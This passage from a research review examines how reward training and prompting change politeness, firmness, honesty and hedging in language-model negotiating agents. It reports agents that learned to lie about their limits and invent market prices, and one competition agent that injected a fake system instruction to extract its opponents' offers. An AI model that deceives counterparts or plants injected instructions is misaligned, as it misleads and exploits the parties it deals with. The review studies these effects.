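$$r = \frac{p_{\max}-p_{\text{deal}}}{p_{\max}-p_{\min}}$$

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. In Craigslist, p_max is the seller's listing price and p_min is the buyer's private target.

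Job Interview and the two goods-dividing tasks use an S-shaped curve instead:

$$r = \frac{\sigma\left(\frac{z-m}{0.2}\right)-\sigma\left(\frac{-m}{0.2}\right)}{\sigma\left(\frac{1-m}{0.2}\right)-\sigma\left(\frac{-m}{0.2}\right)}, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here z is the agent's result as a fraction of the best possible one, and m is the fraction it would get from a reference deal that is fair to both sides. If m is 0.5, improving z from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.27 to the reward, but improving it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.05. The fair deal only determines where the curve is steepest. Taking more always increases the reward, and the opponent's result is not part of it. But because the last few points add so little, this reward gives the agent less reason to be ruthless than a raw point total would.

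Hua and colleagues ran PPO for at most 200 steps per task. The settings they list include no KL penalty, so in theory nothing would keep the agents courteous if courtesy lowered their score.

### Polite messages after imitation and after reward

Hua and colleagues counted the share of messages to the opponent that contained courteous language in four of the six tasks.

| Task | Untrained | After SFT | After PPO | Where PPO started |
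|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaSiNo | 16% | 10% | 59% | Untrained model |
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 8% | 15% | 36% | Untrained model |
| Craigslist | 53% | 15% | 51% | SFT model |
| Job Interview | 35% | 12% | 40% | Unclear |

Supervised fine-tuning on example negotiations lowered courtesy in three of the four tasks, probably because the examples were curt. In all four tasks, the models trained on reward ended up about as courteous as the untrained models or much more so.

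Only the Craigslist row is clearly a sequence in which imitation removed courtesy and reward brought it back. In CaSiNo and Deal-or-No-Deal, Hua and colleagues applied PPO directly to the untrained model, and the SFT models were a side experiment. For Job Interview, they contradict themselves by describing PPO as starting from the untrained model but labeling the result as SFT followed by PPO.

In CaSiNo and Deal-or-No-Deal, courtesy rose by 43 and 28 percentage points under reward training alone. In Craigslist, imitation lowered the courtesy rate, and reward training then more than tripled it. Craigslist has no comparison without imitation because PPO failed to improve the untrained buyer. The untrained buyer almost never tried a low opening offer, so training had nothing to reinforce.

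PPO multiplied the odds of a polite message (the number of polite messages for each one that is not polite) by about 7.6 in CaSiNo, 6.5 in Deal-or-No-Deal and 5.9 in Craigslist. Since these factors are similar, the Craigslist model's return to almost exactly its original level may be a coincidence. Something about the training seems to have favoured courtesy by roughly the same amount whatever the starting level. Job Interview fits this pattern if PPO started from the SFT model (a factor of 4.9), but not if it started from the untrained one (1.2).

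The scores give little support to the explanation that courtesy rose because polite messages won better deals. Courtesy rose most in CaSiNo, where the average score improved only from 0.476 to 0.503. In Craigslist, the score improved from 0.318 to 0.583, but courtesy ended at its starting level. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ in how much room they leave for improvement.

The rise could also be a by-product of other changes. Trained agents sent longer messages, which have more chances to include a polite phrase. If every stretch of text is equally likely to contain one, messages five times as long would raise the share of polite messages from 16% to 58% in CaSiNo and from 8% to 34% in Deal-or-No-Deal. Doubling the length would raise the shares only to 29% and 15%. The agents also refused more often. Rejections made up at most 3% of the untrained models' actions, but about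 14% of the trained model's in Deal-or-No-Deal and 20% in Job Interview. An agent that softened its refusals at the same rate as before would write more polite messages because it refused more.

### Firm terms and polite words

The bargaining itself moved in the opposite direction from what the courtesy figures might suggest. Hua and colleagues describe two games over the same item, which was listed at $275 and for which the buyer had a private target of $209. The untrained buyer opened at $209 and eventually accepted $275, for a score of (275 − 275) / (275 − 209), or 0.

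The trained buyer opened at $150, moved to $165 and rejected a counter-offer of $250. Accepting would have earned it a reward of (275 − 250) / 66, or 0.38. It later settled at $190. The formula gives 1.29 for that price, but the reward is capped at 1. The user paid $85 less than with the untrained buyer. The last $19 of that saving earned no extra reward, because any price at or below $209 scores 1.

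The example is typical of how the Craigslist buyer changed, but imitation accounts for more of the change than the final results suggest. The share of games in which the buyer opened below its target rose from 3% to 71% after SFT, and PPO added only another 7 percentage points. PPO mainly made the buyer concede more slowly. On a scale where 0 is the buyer's target and 1 is the listing price, the SFT model's average offer rose from −1.21 to −0.30 by its second proposal, while the PPO model's rose from −1.48 to −0.73.

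Imitation also changed what the buyer said. The share of its messages that mentioned its private target fell from 52.7% before training to 1.0% after SFT, while the share that referred to market prices rose from 3.7% to 29.6%. The buyer had no information about market prices, so it invented at least some of these comparisons. Reward training then made commitment phrases such as "final offer" more common. Hua and colleagues report them in 13.3% of messages in one part of the paper and 23% in another, up from about 3% before PPO.

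In Marketplace, where training again combined SFT with PPO, the untrained buyer revealed its budget or maximum price in 62% of its opening messages. After training, the buyer almost never did, and its average opening offer fell from 96% of its maximum price to 36%.

CaSiNo separates courtesy from accommodation most clearly, because Hua and colleagues measured both there and started PPO from the untrained model. Before training, the agent conceded too much in 17.3% of games, and its courtesy was 16%. Imitation raised excessive concessions to 29.4% of games and lowered courtesy to 10%. PPO, compared with the same untrained model, lowered excessive concessions to 13.6% and raised courtesy to 59%. Across the three agents, courtesy was higher where excessive concessions were rarer.

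Firm wording and firm conduct did not reliably go together either. In Deal-or-No-Deal, the agent gave in less after a rejection once it had been trained with PPO, but the share of its messages containing commitment language stayed at 2%. The SFT model used such language in 23% of its messages and failed to reach a deal in 4.5% of games, compared with 0.5% for the PPO model.

Hua and colleagues call the overall result "polite commitment", in which the agent expresses clear limits in cooperative language. The published shares are consistent with this but do not establish that individual messages were both polite and firm. In Job Interview, 40% of the trained agent's messages were polite and 43% were firm, but these could be entirely different messages, with the agent thanking its opponent in one turn and issuing an ultimatum in the next. The same is true of the other three tasks, since the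 two shares never add up to more than 100%.

Reward training can make an agent more accommodating. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports nearly the reverse of the CaSiNo result. Imitation training made its agents hold out for good terms, and reinforcement learning then made them more eager to close the deal. The reward did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and foolishly accepting. Whether an agent becomes less accommodating therefore depends on which behavior is rewarded when no deal is worth having.

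### A buyer trained with no KL penalty

Liu, Chen and colleagues designed a reward that does make this distinction. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, they trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer to haggle over Amazon products. If the buyer has a budget B, the seller has a cost C, and they agree on a price P, the reward is

$$R = \frac{B-P}{|B-C|}$$

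with a floor of −1 and a ceiling of 1. Neither side knows the other's limit. When the budget exceeds the cost, the buyer earns 1 for paying no more than the seller's cost and 0 for spending its whole budget. When the cost exceeds the budget, any deal earns a negative reward, because the seller may not sell below cost. Walking away earns 0, and offering more than the budget or breaking the required format earns −1.

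The seller was a frozen copy of the same model. Each iteration of training covered 512 negotiations of up to six rounds, and the KL penalty was zero. Over 60 iterations, Liu and colleagues observed four phases:

1. For the first 12 iterations, the buyer's opening offers fell sharply. It had previously opened close to its budget.
2. Up to about iteration 20, the offers were so low that the seller often refused to deal. Conversations grew longer, and the reward stalled.
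3. Up to about iteration 30, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly, and more negotiations ended in agreement.
4. From then on, it lowered its opening offers again, but this time the deal rate stayed near 90%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to sophisticated verbal persuasion. They tested the trained buyer on 128 new products against its training opponent, the same opponent model with prompts that changed its manner, and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model not used in training.

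| Seller | Reward before | Reward after | Deals before | Deals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training opponent, neutral prompt | 0.013 | 0.766 | 73% | 92% |
| Begging | −0.017 | 0.695 | 59% | 77% |
| Insulting | −0.158 | 0.499 | 35% | 73% |
| Unyielding | −0.369 | 0.117 | 1% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4, neutral prompt | −0.274 | 0.408 | 61% | 75% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that "artificial empathy" makes untrained models do badly against a seller that begs for a higher price in desperate language, but the untrained buyer's reward was only 0.03 lower against this seller than against a neutral one. Begging lowered the trained buyer's reward by 0.07, and insults lowered it by 0.27. Before training, the buyer's main problem was that it gave away its budget to every seller and sometimes offered more than it had. The results therefore show that the buyer became much less accommodating, but they provide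 little evidence about compassion.

Liu and colleagues write that this kind of training addresses the excessive politeness of assistant models, but they measured prices and deals and did not count courteous wording. The only direct evidence on wording is a pair of transcripts about the same bottle of cologne, listed at $70. The buyer's budget was $56, and the seller's cost was $23.24.

The untrained buyer said that $70 was too high and asked "How about $50 for one?" When the seller wanted $60, the buyer offered $56 and volunteered that this was its maximum budget. The seller accepted, which left the buyer with a reward of 0. The trained buyer opened with "Can you sell it for $10? I'm really tight on budget." It then offered $25, which it called fair, and finally $30, saying "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The seller accepted, which gave the buyer a reward of (56 − 30) / 32.76,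 or 0.79.

Neither buyer thanked, complimented or apologised to the seller. Both phrased some offers as questions, which is mildly polite, and the trained buyer explained its low bid by saying its budget was tight. There was little courtesy to lose, partly because the buyer was prompted to speak concisely and cut to the chase. The polite phrases in the second transcript, "Sorry" and "I appreciate the offer", came from the seller, which was not trained to bargain.

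The transcripts also weaken the claim about persuasion. The trained buyer's opening closely copies the prompt's example of a valid reply, in which a buyer pleads a tight budget and asks for a price of $10. The seller then revealed that it could not go below $30, and the buyer ended up at $30. Slow concessions and the seller's disclosure would explain this result without much rhetorical skill. The buyer did clearly become less candid with training. The untrained buyer disclosed its real limit, whereas the trained buyer claimed a limit of $30 when it could have paid $56.

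*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports the same kind of strategy in a seller that negotiated with several buyers at once and earned reward only for economic results. The seller learned to set high reference prices and to probe for the buyer willing to pay most.

### Pleasantries alongside falling honesty

A buyer agent that becomes less accommodating may only be more loyal to its user. Lying to the seller is better evidence of its disposition, because an agent can protect its user's money without inventing facts, by refusing an offer or keeping its limit private.

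*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured honesty directly. Its agents bargained over everyday goods such as a kilogram of rice. In each round, buyer and seller simultaneously submitted a price and a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, the difference between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, as a buyer, as a seller, or as both. They used two training algorithms, GRPO and a variant called CISPO, with a very weak KL penalty of 0.001.

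Another language model, GPT-5.2, rated how truthful the agents were about their own limits, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for helpfulness even against their own interest. The untrained model scored about 2. Training the model as a buyer moved the price in the buyer's favour by about 45% of the surplus and lowered the honesty score by about 0.35 points. Training it as a seller with GRPO moved the price in the seller's favour by 35% of the surplus and lowered the score by 0.44 points. With CISPO, the price moved by 47% and the score fell by 0.72 points. The seller trained with CISPO got an average price slightly above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on the average deal.

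Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare a conversation by the untrained model with one by the CISPO model trained in both roles. The messages were nearly identical and blandly pleasant, but the trained model made offers that the other party could not afford. This fits the surface-style reading, but it is only one example. There is much more evidence for the fall in honesty, which appeared at four price levels and which a second judge, from another company, confirmed.

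The experiment provides only limited evidence about disposition. Models without any bargaining training also misled their opponents. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored only between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty when they knew both parties' limits and their opponents did not. These models may treat bluffing as part of haggling, as many people do, and behave better elsewhere. Training on a game that rewards bluffing might therefore make a model a better player without making it a less considerate assistant.

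The second feature is the format, in which the agent writes its price and its message in separate fields, so it can learn to change the price without changing its pleasantries. Liu and colleagues' buyer also separates its talk from its formal offer, and some SocialRL tasks combine free messages with structured proposals. An agent that had to haggle entirely in prose might find it harder to separate the price from the pleasantries.

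To test whether the messages mattered, Miceli-Barone and colleagues also removed them from the conversation without retraining the agents. In the setting where the CISPO seller did not know the buyer's limit, this cut its deal rate from 63% to 2.5%. They conclude that its aggressive offers needed "textual smoothing" to succeed. This makes it less likely that courtesy survived only because the messages had no effect. But removing the messages also removed arguments and false claims, and it put the seller in an unfamiliar situation, so it is unclear from this test how much of the smoothing was politeness.

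### What a count of polite phrases can miss

Hua and colleagues define a polite message only as one that contains courteous language. They publish no word list, classifier or rating instructions, so a reader cannot tell whether "I understand" or "that's fair" would count. A simple phrase detector could also mistake a verbal tic for courtesy, and another experiment shows that such a detector could be badly misleading.

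In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar trained sellers to maximize the value of a contract. They varied the learning rate, which determines the size of each training update. Before training, the smallest seller (2.3 billion effective parameters) began 16.1% of its turns with "I appreciate". After training at three times the standard learning rate, it bargained better and the share was almost unchanged at 17.5%. At ten times the standard rate, the share rose to 53.4%.

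This last seller's writing had collapsed into a template, although a count of polite phrases would rank it as by far the most courteous. When it failed to reach a deal, it repeated one refusal to concede in all twelve of its turns. More than 90% of its turns contained stray fragments of computer formatting, and some included unfilled placeholders where it should have described its own business. It had come to open routinely with "I appreciate", whether or not the buyer had done anything to appreciate.

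The increase from 16% to 53% is close to the increase from 16% to 59% that Hua and colleagues found in CaSiNo. Their trained agent bargained sensibly, so it had not collapsed in the same way, but a stock opening phrase could still account for much of the rise. Counting the different polite phrases the agent used and checking whether it used them at appropriate moments would help to settle this.

Even well-functioning sellers can be courteous in odd ways. In a used-car negotiation, Tabacof and Joglekar's 12-billion-parameter seller thanked the buyer for "being willing to keep the Premium interior" and added "that means a lot to me". It then agreed to the buyer's price of $40,000, provided the deal included a service plan and accessories. The thanks are warm but sound more like a buyer's than a seller's. By a rough measure, this model opened in the buyer's voice in 62% of its car negotiations.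 It may have learned the phrase without connecting it to its role.

Another weakness is the small number of training runs. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version of their seller once. Hua and colleagues evaluated their models repeatedly, but that measures variation between games, not between training runs. They give no margins of error for the shares of polite messages. The self-reinforcing drift that Sinha and colleagues describe could therefore explain some of the changes. Compared with the untrained models, politeness rose substantially in only two of the four tasks, whereas a rise in all four would be unlikely by chance alone. Until someone repeats the training with different random seeds, the claim that courtesy usually survives is safer than the claim that reward training increases it.

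### Opponents that are assistants themselves

Most of these agents trained against language models already trained as assistants. Hua and colleagues do not identify the opponents they used, although their system can use language models, scripts or people. Assistant models tend to concede under pressure and answer politely, so an agent can press for hard terms in pleasant wording and the opponent will rarely walk away. Lewis and colleagues found that people often preferred no deal to giving in to a stubborn bot.

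Gains from training against one kind of opponent may not carry over to another. Tabacof and Joglekar's seller with the "I appreciate" template had trained only against GPT models. It scored 0.11 higher than the untrained seller against a newer GPT model, but no higher against Claude Sonnet 5, which is from a different company. The gain seems to reflect what GPT buyers would accept more than any general skill.

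Liu and colleagues' buyer generalized better, but it also did worse against an unfamiliar opponent. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, it earned about half as much reward as it did against its training opponent, and it closed 75% of its deals. GPT-5.4 as the buyer closed 91% against the same seller, but at prices that earned it less than half as much reward as the trained buyer. The trained buyer's hard bargaining still earned more on average, but it also made more negotiations fail, and people might walk away even more often than GPT-5.4 did.

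## What courteous language earns an agent and what it costs

Liu and colleagues' trained buyer failed to close a quarter of its negotiations with GPT-5.4. If politer wording had kept the seller talking, it would have earned the buyer money, and reward training would have favored it. If wording doesn't affect how the other side responds, only the KL penalty and chance determine whether an agent trained on task reward stays courteous. One way to test whether wording matters is to change an agent's manner through its prompt, without any training, and see whether the outcomes change.

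### The MIT negotiation competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind. People wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then bargained with one another in a round-robin tournament. In all, 278 people took part, 197 of them in the final round, and the agents held more than 180,000 negotiations. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the agents differed only in their prompts.

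In one scenario, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of a chair. In the other two, a rental contract and a job offer, the parties had several issues to settle and could both gain by conceding on one in return for another. Agents could walk away without a deal. For the chair, an agent's score was the difference between the agreed price and its best alternative elsewhere, and a failed negotiation scored zero. In the contract scenarios, an agent could score up to 3,500 points and received 500 if there was no deal. The counterpart agent also rated the negotiation on a questionnaire about fairness, the relationship, and its satisfaction with the process and the result.

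Vaccaro and colleagues measured manner by having another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 on how much it emphasized warmth and, separately, dominance. One of the researchers rated some of the prompts by hand to check the scores.

Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals and left a better impression. They also claimed more value when failed negotiations are counted. But an early version of the paper, which analysed about 120,000 of the negotiations, found that they earned less than other agents when they reached a deal. Dominant agents earned more from the deals they made, but they reduced the total value the two sides created and were no more likely to reach a deal. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), which gave negotiating agents emotions through their prompts, reports a similar trade-off between the likelihood of agreement and bargaining power.

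MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the agents that illustrate the difference. "The Art of the Deal" had a prompt that demanded "ruthless tactics" and dismissed fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value because so many of its negotiations failed. "Therapist 2.0" had a prompt that began "Your goal over anything else is to build rapport" and then told the agent to use what it learned from listening to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. This agent did well at reaching deals, claiming value for itself, creating joint value and making a good impression on its counterparts.

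Therapist 2.0 clearly used warmth as a bargaining tool. Its prompt called for sympathetic wording and selfish conduct, and the model produced both. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant interaction between warmth and dominance, so the two did not seem to interfere with each other. This supports the surface-style reading, at least for prompted manner.

The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", sent its counterparts what looked like a system instruction to list their planned offers, then used the answers against them. It did not rely on warmth, and it ranked in the bottom 4% for the impression it left. That lowered its place in the competition, which counted impressions, but it would have done better under a task reward that measured only money.

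### Warm wording or soft terms

A warm prompt changes an agent's wording, but it may also make the agent more accommodating, meaning more willing to accept an offer. Such an agent would reach more deals and earn less from each, which is the pattern in the early version of the paper. The competition therefore doesn't establish that polite phrases helped.

The transcripts give slightly more direct evidence about wording. The warmth of a prompt correlated at 0.67 with how often the agent expressed gratitude, and gratitude was associated with reaching deals and with higher value. But negotiators often thank each other because they have just agreed, so the deal may have caused some of the gratitude. People also chose their own prompts, and those who asked for warmth may have written better prompts in other respects.

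Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, provide evidence that personality prompts can change the outcome of a negotiation even when agents cannot converse freely. They told agents to be "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and four similar things, or gave them the opposite adjectives. In their bargaining task, a buyer and a seller could only use structured commands to offer a price, accept or leave. Disagreeable agents still reached almost no deals. With GPT-4o, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 37% to 1% with disagreeable prompts and rose to 71% with agreeable ones.

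The disagreeable agents still negotiated. GPT-4o moved away from its opening offer in 90% of its negotiations, compared with 95% under the ordinary prompt, but it almost never accepted an offer. A milder prompt, which asked for agents that were direct, skeptical of consensus and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy, also lowered GPT-4o's agreement rate, to 16%, so the harsh adjectives account for only part of the collapse in agreement.

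Negotiators can also reach deals without language when their offers are numbers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers and sellers in a supply chain exchanged only numerical offers and decisions to accept or reject. They agreed in 96.4% of negotiations, so courtesy was not necessary for a deal in this setting. The main patterns of who gained what were the same as when they could talk.

### Team tasks where tone made little difference

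Keluskar and colleagues gave the same personalities to agents working in teams. Teams of three wrote a program, teams of five developed research ideas, and a language model counted the milestones each team reached. The table shows how the results changed when a disagreeable prompt replaced an ordinary one.

| Model | Coding milestones | Research milestones | Bargaining agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
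| GPT-4o | 10.9 → 9.5 | 10.5 → 3.5 | 37% → 1% |
| Grok-3 | 14.4 → 10.9 | 17.0 → 11.8 | 0% under every prompt |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 → 8.8 | 9.7 → 5.8 | 18% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 → 12.4 | 10.5 → 10.8 | 31% → 0% |

The coding teams' conversations changed drastically. In GPT-4o's teams, acknowledgements of a teammate's contribution fell from 56% of the classified speech acts to 7%, and disagreements rose from none to 45%. Yet only Grok-3's teams reached significantly fewer milestones. Keluskar and colleagues' explanation is that code has to follow strict rules and meet a specification however rudely the agents discuss it, whereas a research proposal has no such structure and depends on the discussion itself.

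The coding result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment used only five coding tasks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek both lost some milestones, and the losses might have been statistically significant in a larger experiment. The paper also gives DeepSeek's ordinary coding score as 12.1 in one place, which would make its loss about 27%.

The research losses also don't show that teams need courtesy, because the prompt removed acknowledgements, which are grounding acts, and made the agents selfish as well as unkind. Bluntness alone can evidently be harmless for some models. Under the milder prompt, GPT-4o's research teams recovered to 8.9 milestones and Claude's rose to 12.8, above their ordinary score, while Grok-3's and DeepSeek's teams stayed close to their low scores.

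Prompting models to be agreeable changed little in the team tasks. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that assistant training has already made these models about as cooperative as a prompt can make them. If so, an agent's existing courtesy may be hard to improve on, even where losing it would do harm.

### Changing only the wording

To isolate the effect of courtesy, an experimenter has to keep the move the same and make only its wording more polite. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, did this in Werewolf, a game where two secret werewolves try to survive among five villagers. The players discuss whom they suspect, then vote to execute someone. After each day, every player rates every other player's reliability from 1 to 10.

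The experiment used a system that separates what a player says from how the player says it. An agent first chooses a structured move, such as recommending that player 2 vote to execute player 1, and the system then turns the move into a sentence. Li and colleagues rewrote only the sentence. The rewriter had to preserve the players, the recommended action, the reasons and the degree of certainty. Automatic rules and a second model checked each rewrite, and if two attempts failed, the other players received the original sentence.

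One setting made all of a speaker's accusations, challenges and recommendations blunt. Another made them friendly, for example by adding "let's stick together on this one" to a call for an execution. In the third, the speaker was friendly only to players it trusted, and in the fourth, only to players it distrusted.

Li and colleagues saved 30 games at the start of each day and replayed the days with the new wording, running 2,890 replays including controls. The controls were essential because replaying a day with the original wording still changed 16% of votes.

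Politeness had almost no effect beyond this background variation. In the control replays, reliability ratings moved by an average of 0.62 points, and no politeness setting added more than 0.01. The share of altered votes differed from the control by at most 1.4 percentage points, and every margin of error included zero. Blunt wording changed the targets of night-time actions slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In an exploratory analysis, friendly wording lowered villagers' trust in the speaker by 0.08 points.

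This is the best evidence that politeness by itself may do nothing for an agent, but it covers a narrow kind of politeness. Li and colleagues left out negative politeness, such as indirect or apologetic requests, because it relies largely on hedges, which would have made the speaker seem less certain. They also used only one model, DeepSeek's, and measured effects only within one day of play. Most importantly, Werewolf players cannot leave because someone is rude to them. They have to vote, and they have evidence about who is lying. A negotiator who can walk away has more opportunity to react to tone.

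Models may also differ in how much they react to tone. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared three models' accuracy on test questions under rude, neutral and polite prompts. Very rude prompts gave lower accuracy in 27 of 36 comparisons, but most differences were not statistically significant, and none were for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o-mini, which every agent in the MIT competition used, showed a significant effect on philosophy questions. Courtesy may therefore help an agent when it deals with one company's model but not another's.

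### How often agents say please

Agents are fairly blunt with one another when they aren't instructed to be warm. In ordinary Werewolf games, Li and colleagues classified 88% of the statements that might offend someone as completely direct. Werewolves, who had the most to gain from charm, were about as blunt as the other players.

Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, counted polite words in a cooperative game. Teams of three agents gather materials, build and fight in a simulated world, and each agent can broadcast a short message at every step. "Please", "thanks" or a variant such as "thank you" appeared in 14.0% of messages from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20.9% of those from Gemma 4, a smaller open model from Google. One Gemma agent wrote "Almost there, thanks for waiting", and another asked a teammate to "please prioritize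 me for food".

The word list misses apologies and compliments, so it may undercount courtesy overall. Grounding acts were rare, with acknowledgements in only 5% to 6% of messages and questions in fewer than 2%.

When the researchers limited Gemini's reasoning, its messages shrank from 132 characters to 53, but the share with "please" or "thanks" fell only to 10.4%, so polite messages became more common relative to length. Gemma's share rose to 27.1% with reasoning turned off. The models apparently don't need to deliberate to be polite, as one would expect if politeness is a habit they learned from human text.

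Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% of the maximum to 5.3%, and Gemma's from 8.8% to 3.8%. Gemini was the less polite of the two but coordinated better. It also proposed joint targets, assigned tasks and arranged timing more often, which probably helped more than thanks would have. With only two models, the comparison can't show whether courtesy helped or hurt.

### What the extra words cost

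Courtesy of this kind adds few words. Gemini's messages averaged 28 words and Gemma's 21. If each polite message contained one polite word, courtesy made up about 0.5% of Gemini's words and 1% of Gemma's.

Longer expressions of feeling cost more. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) count output as waste if removing it would lose no useful work. One of their four categories of waste is padding, text that doesn't advance the task, and their example is a customer-service agent that expresses sympathy at length. The other three are repeating known information, fetching the same data twice, and taking detours that prove unnecessary.

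A language model that judged the agents' records classed about 18% of output tokens as waste. Detours generally accounted for most of this waste, so sympathy cannot have been the main source. Zeng and colleagues do not report sympathy's share.

The researchers tested their definition of waste by deleting repetition and padding from agents' reasoning while the agents worked. On software tasks, this cut reasoning by 41% and left the success rate almost unchanged, at 89.5% compared with 89.0%. On tasks that required many different tools, it cut reasoning by 46%, and success fell from 65.0% to 62.3%. However, these tests removed private reasoning, not kind words to customers, and did not include the customer-service tasks. Whether sympathy is waste depends on what counts as useful work. Sympathy may not help an agent change an airline booking, but it could affect whether the customer comes back,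 which the benchmark does not measure.

Zeng and colleagues suggest using their waste labels to train more economical models. A reward based on those labels would directly penalize long expressions of sympathy, so courtesy would begin to affect the score.

Agents that work in groups process each message repeatedly, because they reread the shared conversation on later turns. Suppose two agents exchange 20 messages, each with a five-token pleasantry. They write 100 extra tokens and, if each turn requires rereading the whole conversation, also read 950 extra tokens.

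In *What Should Agents Say?*, Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026) propose a compact message format called PACT to reduce token use. An agent can reason freely, but it passes on only the action it took or proposes, the evidence behind it, and the result. Across two kinds of team and three model sizes, PACT reduced token use by an average of 38.7% while preserving or improving performance. In SWE-agent, a system for fixing software, it cut tokens per solved problem by 47%.

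Most of these savings probably come from leaving out long reasoning and repetition, since courtesy takes up little space. But the format has no place for thanks or apologies, so a team that adopts it would lose them.

Earlier work shows that apparently idle talk can be useful. When agents passed on only their work product, without conversation, their dialogues became longer and used about three times as many tokens as those in other formats. Huang and colleagues explain that the agents had also lost the cues that told them when to stop. A courtesy such as "Thanks, that's all I need" is also a grounding act that ends the conversation.

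### When courtesy should pay

These results suggest a simple calculation. Let d be the probability of a deal and v the average value of a deal to the agent, measured from what it would get by walking away. Its expected gain is then d × v. Suppose courteous wording changes d by Δd and v by Δv, and costs c in extra tokens. For small changes, courtesy pays if

$$\frac{\Delta d}{d}+\frac{\Delta v}{v} \;>\; \frac{c}{d\,v}$$

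The percentage gain in deals has to exceed any percentage loss in the value of each deal by enough to cover the cost of the words.

An agent that closes 60% of its negotiations and gains 0.5 from each deal averages 0.30 per negotiation. If courtesy raises the deal rate to 70% without worsening the terms, the average rises to 0.35. By the KL formula given earlier, with β at 0.05, that difference would raise a 50% rate of courtesy to 73%. But if the courteous agent also accepts worse terms and gains only 0.42 from each deal, its average falls to 0.294, slightly below the original 0.30. To benefit from courtesy, an agent has to be courteous without being more accommodating on terms, as Therapist 2.0 was.

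Courtesy can raise the deal rate only if the other side can walk away and is more likely to stay when treated well. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers behind the MIT competition, warns that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may put up with rudeness. A seller with no other buyer is an example. Courtesy should also help little with a counterpart that compares only numbers, or in a task such as coding where a program can check the result.

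Beyond the current deal, the other side's good opinion is useful only if something later depends on it. The MIT agents negotiated with each partner once, as most agents in training do. An agent that expected to meet the same supplier next month would have more reason to be pleasant, but it would not learn this from a reward based on today's price.

A developer pays for every token, but length affects training only if the reward penalizes it. Hua and colleagues trained their agents on a reward based only on the deal, and the agents' politeness held steady or rose. Suppose a developer added a penalty of 0.001 per token. A five-token thank-you that had no effect on the deal would lower the reward by 0.005, and with β at 0.05, an agent that said it 50% of the time would still say it about 48% of the time. A 60-token expression of sympathy would lower the reward by 0.06, and its use would fall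 from 50% to 23%. A length penalty should therefore leave agents brief and still fairly polite.

Even where courtesy raises an agent's reward at first, the benefit may not last if both sides are training. A seller that accepts a lower price because the buyer thanked it loses reward, so training should teach it to ignore thanks, and the buyer's courtesy would then bring no benefit. A frozen partner keeps its initial response to tone, so the benefit is more likely to last when an agent trains against one.

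## Hedging under preference rewards and correctness rewards

A hedge, unlike a thank-you, changes what a message claims. Someone who reads "I think the capital is Nouakchott" gets an answer and a warning that it may be wrong, and may decide to check. If training removes the warning without making the model right more often, the model's replies become more misleading.

Researchers measure a model's uncertainty in four ways, and the results don't always agree. Internal confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own tokens, which users normally don't see. Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked, such as "confidence: 70%". A verbal hedge is wording such as "probably". Abstaining means giving no answer.

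*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), an essay on how assistant training affects honesty, describes a model that reports 70% confidence on 50 trivia questions and answers 35 correctly. Its reported confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if every reply reads "The answer is X", a reader who believes the replies will be wrong 30% of the time. An experiment that improves one measure of uncertainty may therefore leave others unchanged.

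### How raters and an early reward model treated hedges

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested how an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project scores hedges. They took 183 questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" and scored replies in 30 phrasings that language models often use. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average. Confident wording, such as "I'm 100% certain it's", scored 0.82, and hedged wording scored −1.86.

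Developers usually train reward models so that the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater would prefer one text to the other. If that holds here, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording implies that raters would choose the plain version more than 99% of the time.

Human raters showed a much weaker bias against hedging than the reward model did. Zhou and colleagues examined four collections of preference data used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Confident wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), so raters did not favour extra confidence either. The texts they judged differed in many ways besides hedging, so these results are not strictly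 comparable with those for the reward model. Still, a mild dislike among raters may have become a heavy penalty in the reward model, perhaps because a phrase like "I'm not sure" is easy to detect.

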